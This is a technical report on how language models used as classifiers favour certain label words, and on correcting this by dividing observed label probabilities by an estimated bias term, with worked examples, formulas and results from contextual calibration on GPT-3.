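# Correcting a language model's label probabilities by dividing out an estimated bias

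## Label probabilities and how they come to be biased

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. People often use such models as classifiers, for example to decide whether a review is favourable or a tweet hateful, by comparing the probabilities of a few chosen words. Those probabilities tend to favour one answer regardless of the input. A family of corrections estimates this bias and divides it out. The methods differ mainly in whether they estimate the bias from inputs with no content, ordinary inputs without labels, or inputs labelled with the right answers.

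### From a prompt to a label

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduce the procedure with a prompt for judging film reviews:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The frame of "Input:" and "Sentiment:" is the template. The first two lines are few-shot examples, solved cases that show the model the task without changing its parameters. A prompt without them is "zero-shot". The last line contains the review to classify and ends where the label would go. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, which the prompt's writer chooses to stand for the two classes. "Good" and "Bad" would express the same task but give different probabilities.

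To classify "Amazing.", one runs the model on this text and looks up the probabilities of the two label words as the next token. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Positive" gets 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10. The other 0.60 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, which in GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens. Dividing both numbers by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.75 and 0.25. This is the observed distribution, and the label with the larger share is the prediction. For an input $x$ and a set of label words $L$, if $P$ is the model's raw next-token probability, the observed probability of label $y$ is

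$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} P(y' \mid x)}$$

The rescaling is necessary because other words compete with the label words for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option, "Whirlpool bath", loses probability to "Bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but is not one of the options. Rescaling makes the label probabilities sum to one but does not restore what each label lost, so if "Positive" has more near-synonyms than "Negative", the ratio between them stays biased against "Positive".

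Labels that span several tokens are harder to score. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) found that some models split "toxic" into "to" and "xic", so a program that checks only the first token misreads correct answers. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) arranges all the labels in a tree of tokens and runs the model along its branches, which also handles labels that start the same way, such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined".

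### Two words with more than one meaning

In this report, "bias" means a model's tendency to give certain answers higher probability regardless of the input, as defined in *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024). This differs from social prejudice, though both can occur in the same task. For example, a model that marks most tweets as hateful, whoever they are about, is biased towards the answer "hate".

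A model that gives one answer often is not necessarily biased. If four in five reviews are favourable, a good classifier should answer "Positive" about four times in five. A correct overall share also doesn't show that the individual answers are correct. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had Zephyr-7B label tweets, 43.0% of which were hate speech. The model labelled exactly 43.0% as hate speech, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

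Reif and Schwartz measure bias in two ways. One is the distance between the model's average label probabilities and an even split, with each true class weighted equally. The other is how much accuracy varies across the classes. A model that gives two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for every input has averages close to an even split, but it always predicts the first label.

"Calibration" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In the names of the bias corrections, it means removing a lean towards one label. Zhao and colleagues borrow this sense from measuring instruments. A weighing scale that shows 20 grams when empty needs zeroing, and a classifier that leans towards "Positive" needs a similar correction. Statisticians use the word for a match between confidence and accuracy. In that sense a classifier is well calibrated if, as Dhar and colleagues put it, predictions made with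 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. They add that methods which subtract a lean aim at accuracy and not at this match. For example, a classifier could be equally accurate on good and bad reviews, and so have no lean, yet report 95% confidence while being right 80% of the time. Zeroing would not correct this overconfidence.

### Leans that come from the prompt and the label words

Zhao and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In one experiment, they drew ten sets of four examples from SST-2, a balanced dataset of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and tested every order of each set on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of the model. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 93.4%. One prompt with two examples scored 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review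 first. The variance stayed high even with sixteen examples.

Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases. Majority-label bias favours labels that are frequent in the prompt. When the prompt contained only one example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label. Zhao and colleagues attribute to this a drop in mean accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9% when they added one example to an empty prompt on DBPedia, a task with 14 topics. Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt, and it can be stronger than majority-label bias. After three positive examples followed by one negative, GPT-3 answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of the reviews. Common-token bias favours words that are frequent in the model's training text. On DBPedia, where all topics are equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the correlation between a label word's frequency on the web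 and the rate at which GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

Later work confirms the first of these in an extreme case. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on items of the other class. On the main task, telling dogs from cats by description, every model's accuracy was 12% or lower, and three of the models did almost as badly or worse on sentiment. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight examples carried the label opposite to the test item's, but got none right when all eight did.

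The order of examples appears to affect accuracy less than it did in 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, shuffled the examples for 14 open models and GPT-5 nano and found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. This is not directly comparable with a gap between the best and worst order, but it suggests that swings of 39 points are now unusual. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a mechanism that counteracts bias towards the most recent label. In a model of 4 billion parameters, two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) lower the probability of whichever label came last. The model favours that label when these heads are switched off. When they are on, this bias disappears on average, but reordering still changed the ratio between the two labels' probabilities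 by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, the rate of false alarms depended noticeably on whether the example nearest the query was labelled "illicit" or "benign".

Language models do favour some label words over others, but there is less support for common-token bias as the explanation. Guo and Yuan tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words. For ten of the pairs, they kept the same film reviews as examples and changed only the words. With eight balanced examples, Llama-3 answered "kind" rather than "cruel" 99% of the time, but split 59 to 41 between "strong" and "weak". In the 14 cases where a model had settled on one word of a pair and the two differed clearly in frequency, it chose the more common word only 7 times. The model's own output for a prompt containing only the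 answer slot was a better predictor, correctly indicating the favoured word in 28 of 37 cases. The bias seems to depend on the particular word and model, so word frequencies cannot replace measuring it directly.

### Leans that come from the subject matter

The vocabulary of the input texts can also bias the answer. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that reads medical descriptions and answers "sick" or "healthy". People write such descriptions mostly about sick patients, so everyday medical words often appear with "sick" in the training text and make the model more likely to answer "sick" even when the patient is healthy.

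To measure the effect of vocabulary on label probabilities, Fei and colleagues fed strings of random words to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When the words came from TweetEval-hate, a set of tweets for hate-speech detection with two nearly equal classes, the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. With random English words, it favored neither label. Neither kind of string has a meaning, so the difference must come from the vocabulary. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and score it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two label distributions, so that 0 means no effect and 1 is the largest possible. TweetEval-hate scores about 0.45. Words from SST-2, a set of film reviews, showed no such effect.

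On the datasets with the highest bias scores, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, regardless of the examples in the prompt. Larger versions of GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, did no better on such tasks. Renaming the classes "X" and "Y" removed the bias, but it also prevented the model from using what it had learned about the word "hate". Once Fei and colleagues corrected for the bias, the meaningful names gave the best results.

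Vocabulary can hardly be the whole explanation, because different models show different biases on the same texts. Kotte gave the same tweets from TweetEval-hate to three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions). Mistral-7B labeled 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets as hateful, Qwen2.5-7B 53.3%, and Zephyr 23.9%. On offensive language, Zephyr had the opposite bias and missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets. Kotte suspects that the later stages of training cause these differences, but the three models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

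### How much of this remains

These biases persist in 2026, though larger and instruction-tuned models usually show less of them, as Bhatt and Ivanova found across twelve open-weight models in *RBCorr* (2026). In LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, instruction tuning reduced the bias on one task but not on another. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), the share of news stories that the base version assigned to a topic differed from the true share by 10.45 percentage points on average, compared with 5.54 for the instruction-tuned version. Guo and Yuan found no such improvement on film reviews. Given eight balanced examples, the base version answered "positive" 89% of the time and the tuned version 90%.

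Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. Across ten models and 279 tasks, Reif and Schwartz found that instruction tuning made accuracy more even across classes but often moved the average probabilities further from an even split. They interpret this to mean that the tuned models had become more confident about some classes but not others.

Commercial models can also strongly favour one label when the prompt has no examples. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on classifying students as "active" or "reflective" learners. GPT-4o correctly labelled 65 of the 73 reflective students but only 23 of the 80 active ones. Gemini correctly labelled 78 of the active students but only 3 of the reflective ones. Because the models favoured opposite labels, a correction estimated on one would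 have made the other's bias worse.

### A wrong cut-off

Correcting a biased model's label probabilities is worthwhile only if they still help distinguish good reviews from bad ones. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "Positive" that GPT-3 gave to each of 25 reviews. With two labels, choosing the more probable one means answering "Positive" whenever its share exceeds 0.5. Under that rule GPT-3 produced frequent false positives, because many negative reviews also scored above 0.5. But most positive reviews scored higher still, so a higher cut-off could separate the two groups. Moving it to 0.68, which makes a review at 0.60 count as negative, gave 94% accuracy on the validation set.

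Every correction of this kind depends on an ordering that already exists in the model's probabilities. If good and bad reviews had received the same spread of probabilities, no threshold would have beaten chance. Finding the best threshold also required the correct labels for the validation set, which someone with only a prompt and a handful of examples does not have. Zhao and colleagues avoided this requirement with contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from the model's answer to a content-free input such as "N/A".

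## The product model: observed probability as unbiased probability times bias

Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68, which made GPT-3 accurate in the example above, has the same effect as dividing the odds of "Positive" by 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. The product model extends this to any number of labels. Under this model, each observed probability is an unbiased probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the label but not on the input. Dividing by that factor recovers the unbiased distribution.

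### The formula and its inverse

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the observed distribution, which the formula in the previous section called $p(y \mid x)$. From here on, $p$ stands for the unbiased distribution. The bias term $b(y)$ is one positive number per label. The product model is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, b(y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, b(y')$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the observed probabilities sum to one. It differs between inputs, but for any one input it is the same for all labels, so it drops out when one compares two labels. Dividing by the bias term and rescaling inverts the formula:

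$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)/b(y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)/b(y')}$$

For example, suppose a dataset has two equally common kinds of review. "Warm" reviews are positive with probability 0.8 and "cool" reviews with probability 0.2. The bias favours "Positive" by 3 to 1. For a warm review, multiplying 0.8 by 3 and 0.2 by 1 gives 2.4 and 0.2. Their sum is 2.6, so the observed probability of "Positive" is 2.4/2.6 = 0.923. For a cool review, the products are 0.6 and 0.8, so the observed probability is 0.6/1.4 = 0.429.

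We can undo the bias for the warm review by dividing 0.923 by 3 and leaving the 0.077 for "Negative" unchanged. The resulting values, 0.308 and 0.077, are in the ratio 4 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.8 again. The same steps turn 0.429 back into 0.2.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies the same product model to preferences for option letters such as "A", and *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to judging whether a text favours or opposes something.

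Multiplying instead of, say, adding has some theoretical justification. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, consider a person who tries to label data accurately but has a bias. They assume that the biased labels stay as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The biased probability then equals the true one times an exponential factor, rescaled to sum to one. In their setting the factor depends on the label and on whether the case belongs to a protected group, such as one defined by sex. If the bias only concerns how often the labeller uses each label overall, the same derivation gives one factor per label. A language model may not depart from the truth in this minimal way, so for language models the product form remains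 an assumption.

Even where the product model holds, the bias term is constant only across inputs in the same setting. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated bias terms in one setting and applied them in another that differed only in the dataset, the language model or the prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. About 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and about 10% of those between language models or between prompt formats.

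### A constant shift of the log-odds

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For two labels $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\log\frac{q(y_1 \mid x)}{q(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} + \log\frac{b(y_1)}{b(y_2)}$$

The last term does not contain $x$, so the bias moves the log-odds of every input by the same amount, which is log 3, or 1.10, in the example. The log-odds rise from 1.39 to 2.48 for warm reviews and from −1.39 to −0.29 for cool reviews, and the difference between them stays at 2.77.

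With two labels, removing the bias is therefore the same as moving the cut-off. An unbiased probability above 0.5 corresponds to an observed probability above 0.75. A warm or cool review falls on the same side of both cut-offs, so the correction changes the confidence but not the decision. It does change the decision for a review with an unbiased probability of 0.4. The bias raises this to 0.67, so the uncorrected classifier labels the review positive. A bias of 3 to 1 causes this kind of error when the unbiased probability is between 0.25 and 0.5.

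*Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) relates this shift to logistic regression, a standard way of adjusting a classifier's probabilities with labelled data. Logistic regression multiplies each log-probability by a slope and adds a constant for each label. The product model is the special case in which the slope is 1, so it can't correct, for example, a classifier whose log-odds are all twice as large as they should be.

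Some methods subtract the bias from the probabilities instead of dividing by it. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference on a plot of two labels' scores, where division rotates the line that separates the labels and subtraction shifts it. If the two probabilities sum to one and the bias term does too, both operations give the same cut-off (0.75 in the example). With three labels they can disagree. For observed probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 and a bias term of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35, division favours the first label and subtraction favours the second.

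A constant shift never changes how inputs rank by the odds between two labels, so a review with higher odds of "Positive" against "Negative" than another still has higher odds after the correction. With three or more labels, though, the shift can change how inputs rank by a single label's share of the total. Suppose one input has unbiased probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, and another has 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. If the bias triples the weight of the last label, the first label's share becomes 0.33 for the first input and 0.28 for the second, which reverses their order.

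### How much a shift can recover

The shift can be worth a lot when a model has collapsed onto one label. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave models logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", in equal numbers. On one test set, Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems. The table follows one problem whose answer was "true", with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one:

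| Answer | Log-probability | Probability before | Constant added | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | −3.49 | 86% | none | 27% |
| true | −5.89 | 8% | 3.25 | 64% |
| false | −6.18 | 6% | 1.55 | 9% |

Adding 3.25 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 26 before rescaling, which was enough to put "true" ahead. Yan and colleagues used the same two constants for every problem in the test set, and accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.2%. The shift corrected 371 answers and made 102 correct answers wrong.

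Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, found much smaller gains on other benchmarks, although two of their three models also belonged to the Qwen3.5 family. The models chose between lettered options, and adding a constant to each letter's score raised average accuracy by at most 1.2 points, even though Dang and Ngo used correct answers to fit the constants. On one model, using a separate set of constants for each benchmark raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

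Part of the difference probably comes from how the two studies determined the model's answer. Yan and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of the whole answer string, including a closing tag. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 33% this way, but 55% on the same test set when they counted only the first token of the label. Dang and Ngo compared single tokens, so summing over a string could not bias their results.

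Dang and Ngo also added constants inside the network, with much larger gains of 8.8 to 10.5 points. These constants were averages of the changes other groups had made when tuning the same models to choose between options. Like a bias term, they were the same for every prompt. But later layers of the network combine them with the input, so their effect on the label probabilities can differ between inputs, whereas a bias term shifts the final scores by the same amount for every input. The models therefore still had room to improve, even though a bias term produced only a small gain.

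Guo and Yuan's models often answered with the same label word of a pair regardless of the review. They found that one constant per condition restored the balance between the two words in all 45 cases. This fits the product model but is weak evidence for it, because moving the cut-off to the median score always splits the answers evenly, provided the scores differ at all. In nine further conditions, the scores contained no information about the input once the common shift was removed, so no bias term could have made those classifiers useful.

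### When only the class shares are wrong

Bayes' rule gives a condition under which the product model is exactly right. By that rule, the probability of a label is proportional to the label's share in the data, $\pi(y)$, times the probability of the input among cases with that label, $f(x \mid y)$. One can read the observed distribution in the same way, as if the language model had its own class shares $\pi_m(y)$ and its own picture of each class, $f_m(x \mid y)$:

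$$p(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y)\, f(x \mid y), \qquad q(y \mid x) \propto \pi_m(y)\, f_m(x \mid y)$$

If the model's picture of each class is correct, so that $f_m = f$, those terms cancel and leave

$$p(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_m(y)}$$

This is the product model with $b(y) = \pi_m(y)/\pi(y)$, where $\pi_m(y)$ is the class share that the model implies and $\pi(y)$ is the true share. Dividing out the bias means dividing each label's observed probability by $\pi_m(y)$ and multiplying it by $\pi(y)$.

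The formula is older than language models. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already call it well known. They consider a medical classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then used on a population in which sickness is rarer. If the classifier gives a patient a 0.8 probability of being sick, and one in ten people in the population is sick, the correction divides the odds of 4 to 1 by 9, giving a probability of 0.31.

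Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with a neural network trained on two classes of equal size. When one class made up 10% of the test set, correcting with the true class proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When that class made up 90%, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.0%. When the two classes were equal in size, accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

The formula holds only if cases within each class are distributed the same way in the new data as in the training data. This is a natural assumption if researchers selected the training cases by class alone. It is harder to justify for language models, because nobody selected the training text by label and there is no table of training cases from which to count the implied class shares.

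The implied shares also differ from the average output, although the two are easy to confuse. In the example, half of all reviews are positive, and the bias of 3 to 1 corresponds to an implied share of 0.75. The average observed probability is (0.923 + 0.429)/2 = 0.676, because warm and cool reviews are equally common in the data. If three quarters of reviews were positive, warm reviews would make up 65% of the data, and the average would be 0.75. Estienne and colleagues derive this discrepancy in general form, showing that dividing by the average output only approximates the best constant shift.

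*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) partially tests whether language models represent the classes correctly, using the fact that a constant shift preserves rankings. If $f_m$ is correct, positive reviews should have higher odds of "Positive" than negative ones, however wrong the class shares are. The AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen positive review ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. For GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the AUROC on film reviews was typically above 0.95 and changed little with the choice and order of the four examples in the prompt. The F1 score, which depends on the model's decisions, barely reached 0.8 on average and varied much more. The implied share of positive reviews was above 0.5 for every prompt except those with four negative examples.

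This shows that the cut-off was a large part of the problem, but not that the model's class probabilities were otherwise correct. Doubling every log-odds, for example, would distort the probabilities without changing the AUROC, and adding a constant to the log-odds would not correct the distortion.

However, the condition is stricter than necessary. The model's estimates of how likely the inputs are within a class can be wrong, as long as they are off by the same factor for every input in the task, because the bias term absorbs that factor. Suppose a model assigns medical vocabulary half its true probability in descriptions of healthy people. If every description in the dataset contains such vocabulary, the odds of "sick" are doubled for every input, and one bias term can correct them. It can't if only some descriptions contain it, because the error then differs between inputs.

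### Many bias terms fit the same output

To estimate the bias term $b(y)$ from the observed distribution, one needs to find only the ratios between its values for different labels, because multiplying every $b(y)$ by 10 also multiplies $Z(x)$ by 10 and leaves $q$ unchanged. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023), for example, fixes one label's factor at 1 and searches for the others. That leaves one unknown ratio for two labels and two for three labels.

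If the bias term may vary freely with the input, the product model is consistent with any unbiased distribution $p$ that has no zeros, because one can set $b(y, x) = q(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)$. In the example, one could set the unbiased probability of positive to 0.5 for both warm and cool reviews, and the bias to 12 to 1 for warm reviews and 3 to 4 for cool ones. This would reproduce the observed 0.923 and 0.429.

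Requiring one bias term for all inputs helps, but not enough. Each row of this table reproduces the same observed probabilities:

| Assumed bias (positive to negative) | Unbiased probability, warm | Unbiased probability, cool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.923 | 0.429 | 0.676 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 12 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.279 |

In every row, the odds of "Positive" are 16 times as high for warm reviews as for cool ones. The observed distribution determines this ratio but not the overall level of the odds. More inputs of the same sort wouldn't help, since each bias term would fit them equally well.

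Every estimator therefore adds an identifying assumption, of which there are four main kinds:

- Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would give all labels the same probability for an input without content.
- Methods that use unlabelled inputs assume that the corrected probabilities should average out to known class shares or, if nobody knows the shares, to an even split.
- Some methods for multiple-choice questions assume that the order of the options makes no difference to the unbiased answer.
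- Methods that use labelled samples assume that the labels are correct and look for the bias term that best fits them.

If we assume an even split, we choose 3 to 1, because only that row of the table has an average of 0.5. This is correct here only because half of the reviews are positive. If the true share of positive reviews were 0.676, the same assumption would introduce a bias into a classifier that had none.

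Labels are not always enough to separate bias from the unbiased probability either. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a closely related result about training language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. They give each person a number for how strongly that person favours responses with some attribute, such as greater length. If enough people have judged the same comparisons, the choices determine how these numbers differ between people, but not their average. Lowering everyone's bias by the same amount and raising the real value of the attribute to match leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so the choices can't distinguish a preference that everyone shares from a difference in quality. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the zero point is a normative choice that can't be derived from the labels.

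The same applies to a classifier. If the people who labelled a stance dataset mistook angry texts for opposition, a correction fitted to their labels will keep that mistake. If the bias differs between inputs, even perfect labels are not enough to determine it, because most texts occur only once, with one label, and a single "Positive" does not distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. One also has to assume that certain groups of inputs share a bias, or that it varies with the input in some regular way.

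### Three meanings of "unbiased"

The identifying assumptions differ partly because researchers want to recover different things. They use "unbiased" in at least three senses.

In one sense, an unbiased answer is the one the model would give without some disturbing influence. Zheng and colleagues use the word this way when they try to separate the effect of an option's content on the model's prediction from the effect of its letter. An answer can be unbiased in this sense and still be wrong, because the model may lack the relevant knowledge.

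Another is the true probability of the label given the input, which Saerens and colleagues want to recover. A classifier that gives this probability is also well calibrated in the statistical sense.

The third is that the model uses the labels equally on average. Bhatt and Ivanova call a model bias-free if, on a dataset with equally common classes, its average log-probability is the same for every answer. They also keep the classes balanced in the calibration set, since even an accurate model would fail this test on unbalanced data.

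The three can disagree on the same data. Suppose that three quarters of the reviews are warm and the rest are cool, so that 65% of all reviews are positive. The observed probabilities are 0.923 and 0.429 as before. The last example in the prompt doubles the odds of "Positive", and a general preference for that word multiplies them by another 1.5, which together give the bias of 3 to 1. The last column of the table adds an occasional borderline review with an observed probability of 0.70.

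| What "unbiased" means | Odds divided by | Warm | Cool | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the influence of the last example | 2 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| True probability | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Equal average use of the labels | about 7 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The borderline review is positive if we remove only the effect of the last example, and negative otherwise. All of these corrections are calculated correctly, but they remove different effects.

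Correct labels can show the total bias but not its sources. With enough labelled reviews, one would find that 80% of the warm ones and 20% of the cool ones are positive, and could work out that the total bias is 3 to 1. To find that a factor of 2 comes from the last example and 1.5 from the preference for a word, one has to change the order of the examples and compare the answers, which requires no labels. Equal average use requires no labels either, but it targets a 50-50 split, which these reviews don't have.

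### Weighting labels and weighting samples

Dividing by a bias term resembles inverse-probability weighting, a standard technique for unrepresentative samples. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, describe the case in which some inputs were more likely than others to end up in the training data. If the chance of selection depends only on the input, each training sample gets the weight

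$$w(x) = \frac{\Pr[\text{selected}]}{\Pr[\text{selected} \mid x]}$$

Suppose an archive contains equally many long and short reviews, and a sample includes 80% of the long ones but only 20% of the short ones. The sample contains half of the archive, so dividing this overall rate by each group's rate gives long reviews a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and short ones a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After weighting, each group again counts for half of the total. These weights change how much each review counts in training, but not the probability that a given review is positive. A bias term changes that probability without changing the mix of reviews.

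Both techniques can address the same bias when selection depends on the label. If positive reviews were three times as likely as negative ones to enter the training data, a perfect classifier trained on that data would give warm reviews a 0.923 probability of being positive and cool reviews 0.429. Dividing the positive-to-negative odds by 3 would correct its output. Giving positive training samples a third of the weight of negative ones would prevent the bias. The medical classifier is the same case, with sick people in place of positive reviews.

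The equivalence is weaker if the sample of reviews is representative but the labels are biased. Jiang and Nachum show that training on weighted samples still yields a classifier for the true labels. In the example, a positive label gets a weight of 0.25 and a negative label 0.75. For warm reviews, of which 92.3% carry a positive label, the weighted totals are 0.231 and 0.058, which restores the ratio of 4 to 1. For cool reviews they are 0.107 and 0.429, or 1 to 4. But the combined weight is now 0.288 for warm reviews and 0.536 for cool ones, so cool reviews get 65% of the training weight although they make up half of the data. Dividing a finished classifier's output by the bias term avoids this side effect because the rescaling happens separately for each input.

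### Confounding in the causal sense

Inverse-probability weighting is also a common remedy for confounding, so corrections for a "confounder" in a language model may seem to do the same thing. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things whose relation is being measured. For instance, if doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, severity affects both who takes the drug and who dies, so the drug can look harmful even if it helps.

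Li and colleagues use "confounding" more loosely. They attribute biased stance labels to a confounding factor that arises from the text's sentiment and the model's preferences about the person or topic in question. A confounder would be a common cause of the text and the model's answer, but sentiment is a feature of the text and one cause of the answer, so "spurious cue" would be more exact.

The causal meaning does fit how the training text was written. A scandal may lead people both to write angrily and to oppose a politician, and a model trained on their posts can learn to treat anger as a sign of opposition. But the usual adjustment for a common cause estimates the relation separately at each value of the confounder, then averages the results, weighted by how common each value is. The product model divides by a bias term instead and does no such averaging.

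One can establish whether sentiment affects the model's answer. If someone rewrites an angry post in a calm tone without changing its stance, and the label changes from "against" to "favour", the tone caused the change.

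## Estimating the bias from inputs without content

Contextual calibration needs no data beyond the prompt itself. One keeps the template and the solved examples, and puts a text without content where the review would go:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: N/A Sentiment:
```

The input "N/A" gives no reason to prefer "Positive" to "Negative", so an unbiased classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%, and Zhao and colleagues use these two probabilities as their estimate of the bias for this prompt.

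Correcting the probabilities for a real review then takes one division per label. Suppose the model gives a review a probability of 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Dividing 0.60 by 0.618 gives 0.971, and dividing 0.40 by 0.382 gives 1.047. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "Positive" 0.48, so the label changes to negative. The correction raises the cut-off for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.618 on the model's original probability.

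Zhao and colleagues used three contentless inputs ("N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string) and averaged the three resulting distributions before dividing. This adds three model runs per prompt, regardless of how many reviews the model then classifies. The estimate holds only for that prompt, so changing the examples, their order or the template requires new runs.

### What the division assumes

Zhao and colleagues write the correction as $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{q}$ lists the observed probabilities, $\mathbf{W}$ is a matrix and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of constants (not the bias term $b(y)$). They set

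$$\mathbf{W} = \operatorname{diag}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{cf})^{-1}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{0}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{cf}$ is the averaged distribution for the contentless inputs. The matrix has $1/0.618$ and $1/0.382$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it divides each label's probability by that label's share on "N/A". This is the division in the product model, except for the rescaling. The general formula in the paper rescales with a softmax, which exponentiates the numbers first. That never changes which label wins, but it changes the confidence: an observed 0.95 becomes 0.80 with the softmax and 0.92 with plain rescaling. Anyone who wants the product model's probabilities should use plain rescaling.

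The identifying assumption becomes clear if one applies the product model to the empty input, written $\varnothing$:

$$q(y \mid \varnothing) \propto p(y \mid \varnothing)\, b(y)$$

If the unbiased distribution gives all labels the same probability on $\varnothing$, the observed distribution is proportional to the bias term and can be used directly as the estimate. Otherwise, the estimate also contains the unbiased probability $p(y \mid \varnothing)$, and the correction wrongly divides the label probabilities for every real input by that factor too. The method also requires the bias on "N/A" to be the same as the bias on a real review, which the product model already assumes by using one bias term for all inputs.

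### Results with GPT-3 and GPT-2

Zhao and colleagues ran tests on six classification datasets, covering sentiment, topic, question type and whether one text follows from another. Their prompts contained zero, one, four or eight examples, and they drew five random sets of examples for each size. The table averages their accuracies over the six datasets.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 2.7B, uncorrected | Corrected | GPT-3 175B, uncorrected | Corrected |
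|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.1% | 51.9% | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 39.0% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 74.6% |
| 4 | 46.1% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 77.3% |

The largest single gain was on DBPedia's 14 topics, where the correction raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy without examples from 22.0% to 59.7%. On the same dataset, a single example lowered the small model's accuracy without the correction. With the correction, adding the example raised accuracy from 38.7% to 61.6%, so the model had learned something from the example that the bias kept from showing in its uncorrected accuracy.

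The choice of examples also mattered less after the correction. On AGNews, a dataset of news stories in four categories, the correction reduced the standard deviation of the large model's accuracy across the five sets of four examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. The spread fell in most conditions, but for the small model with eight examples on TREC, the question-type dataset, it rose from 8.0 to 11.4.

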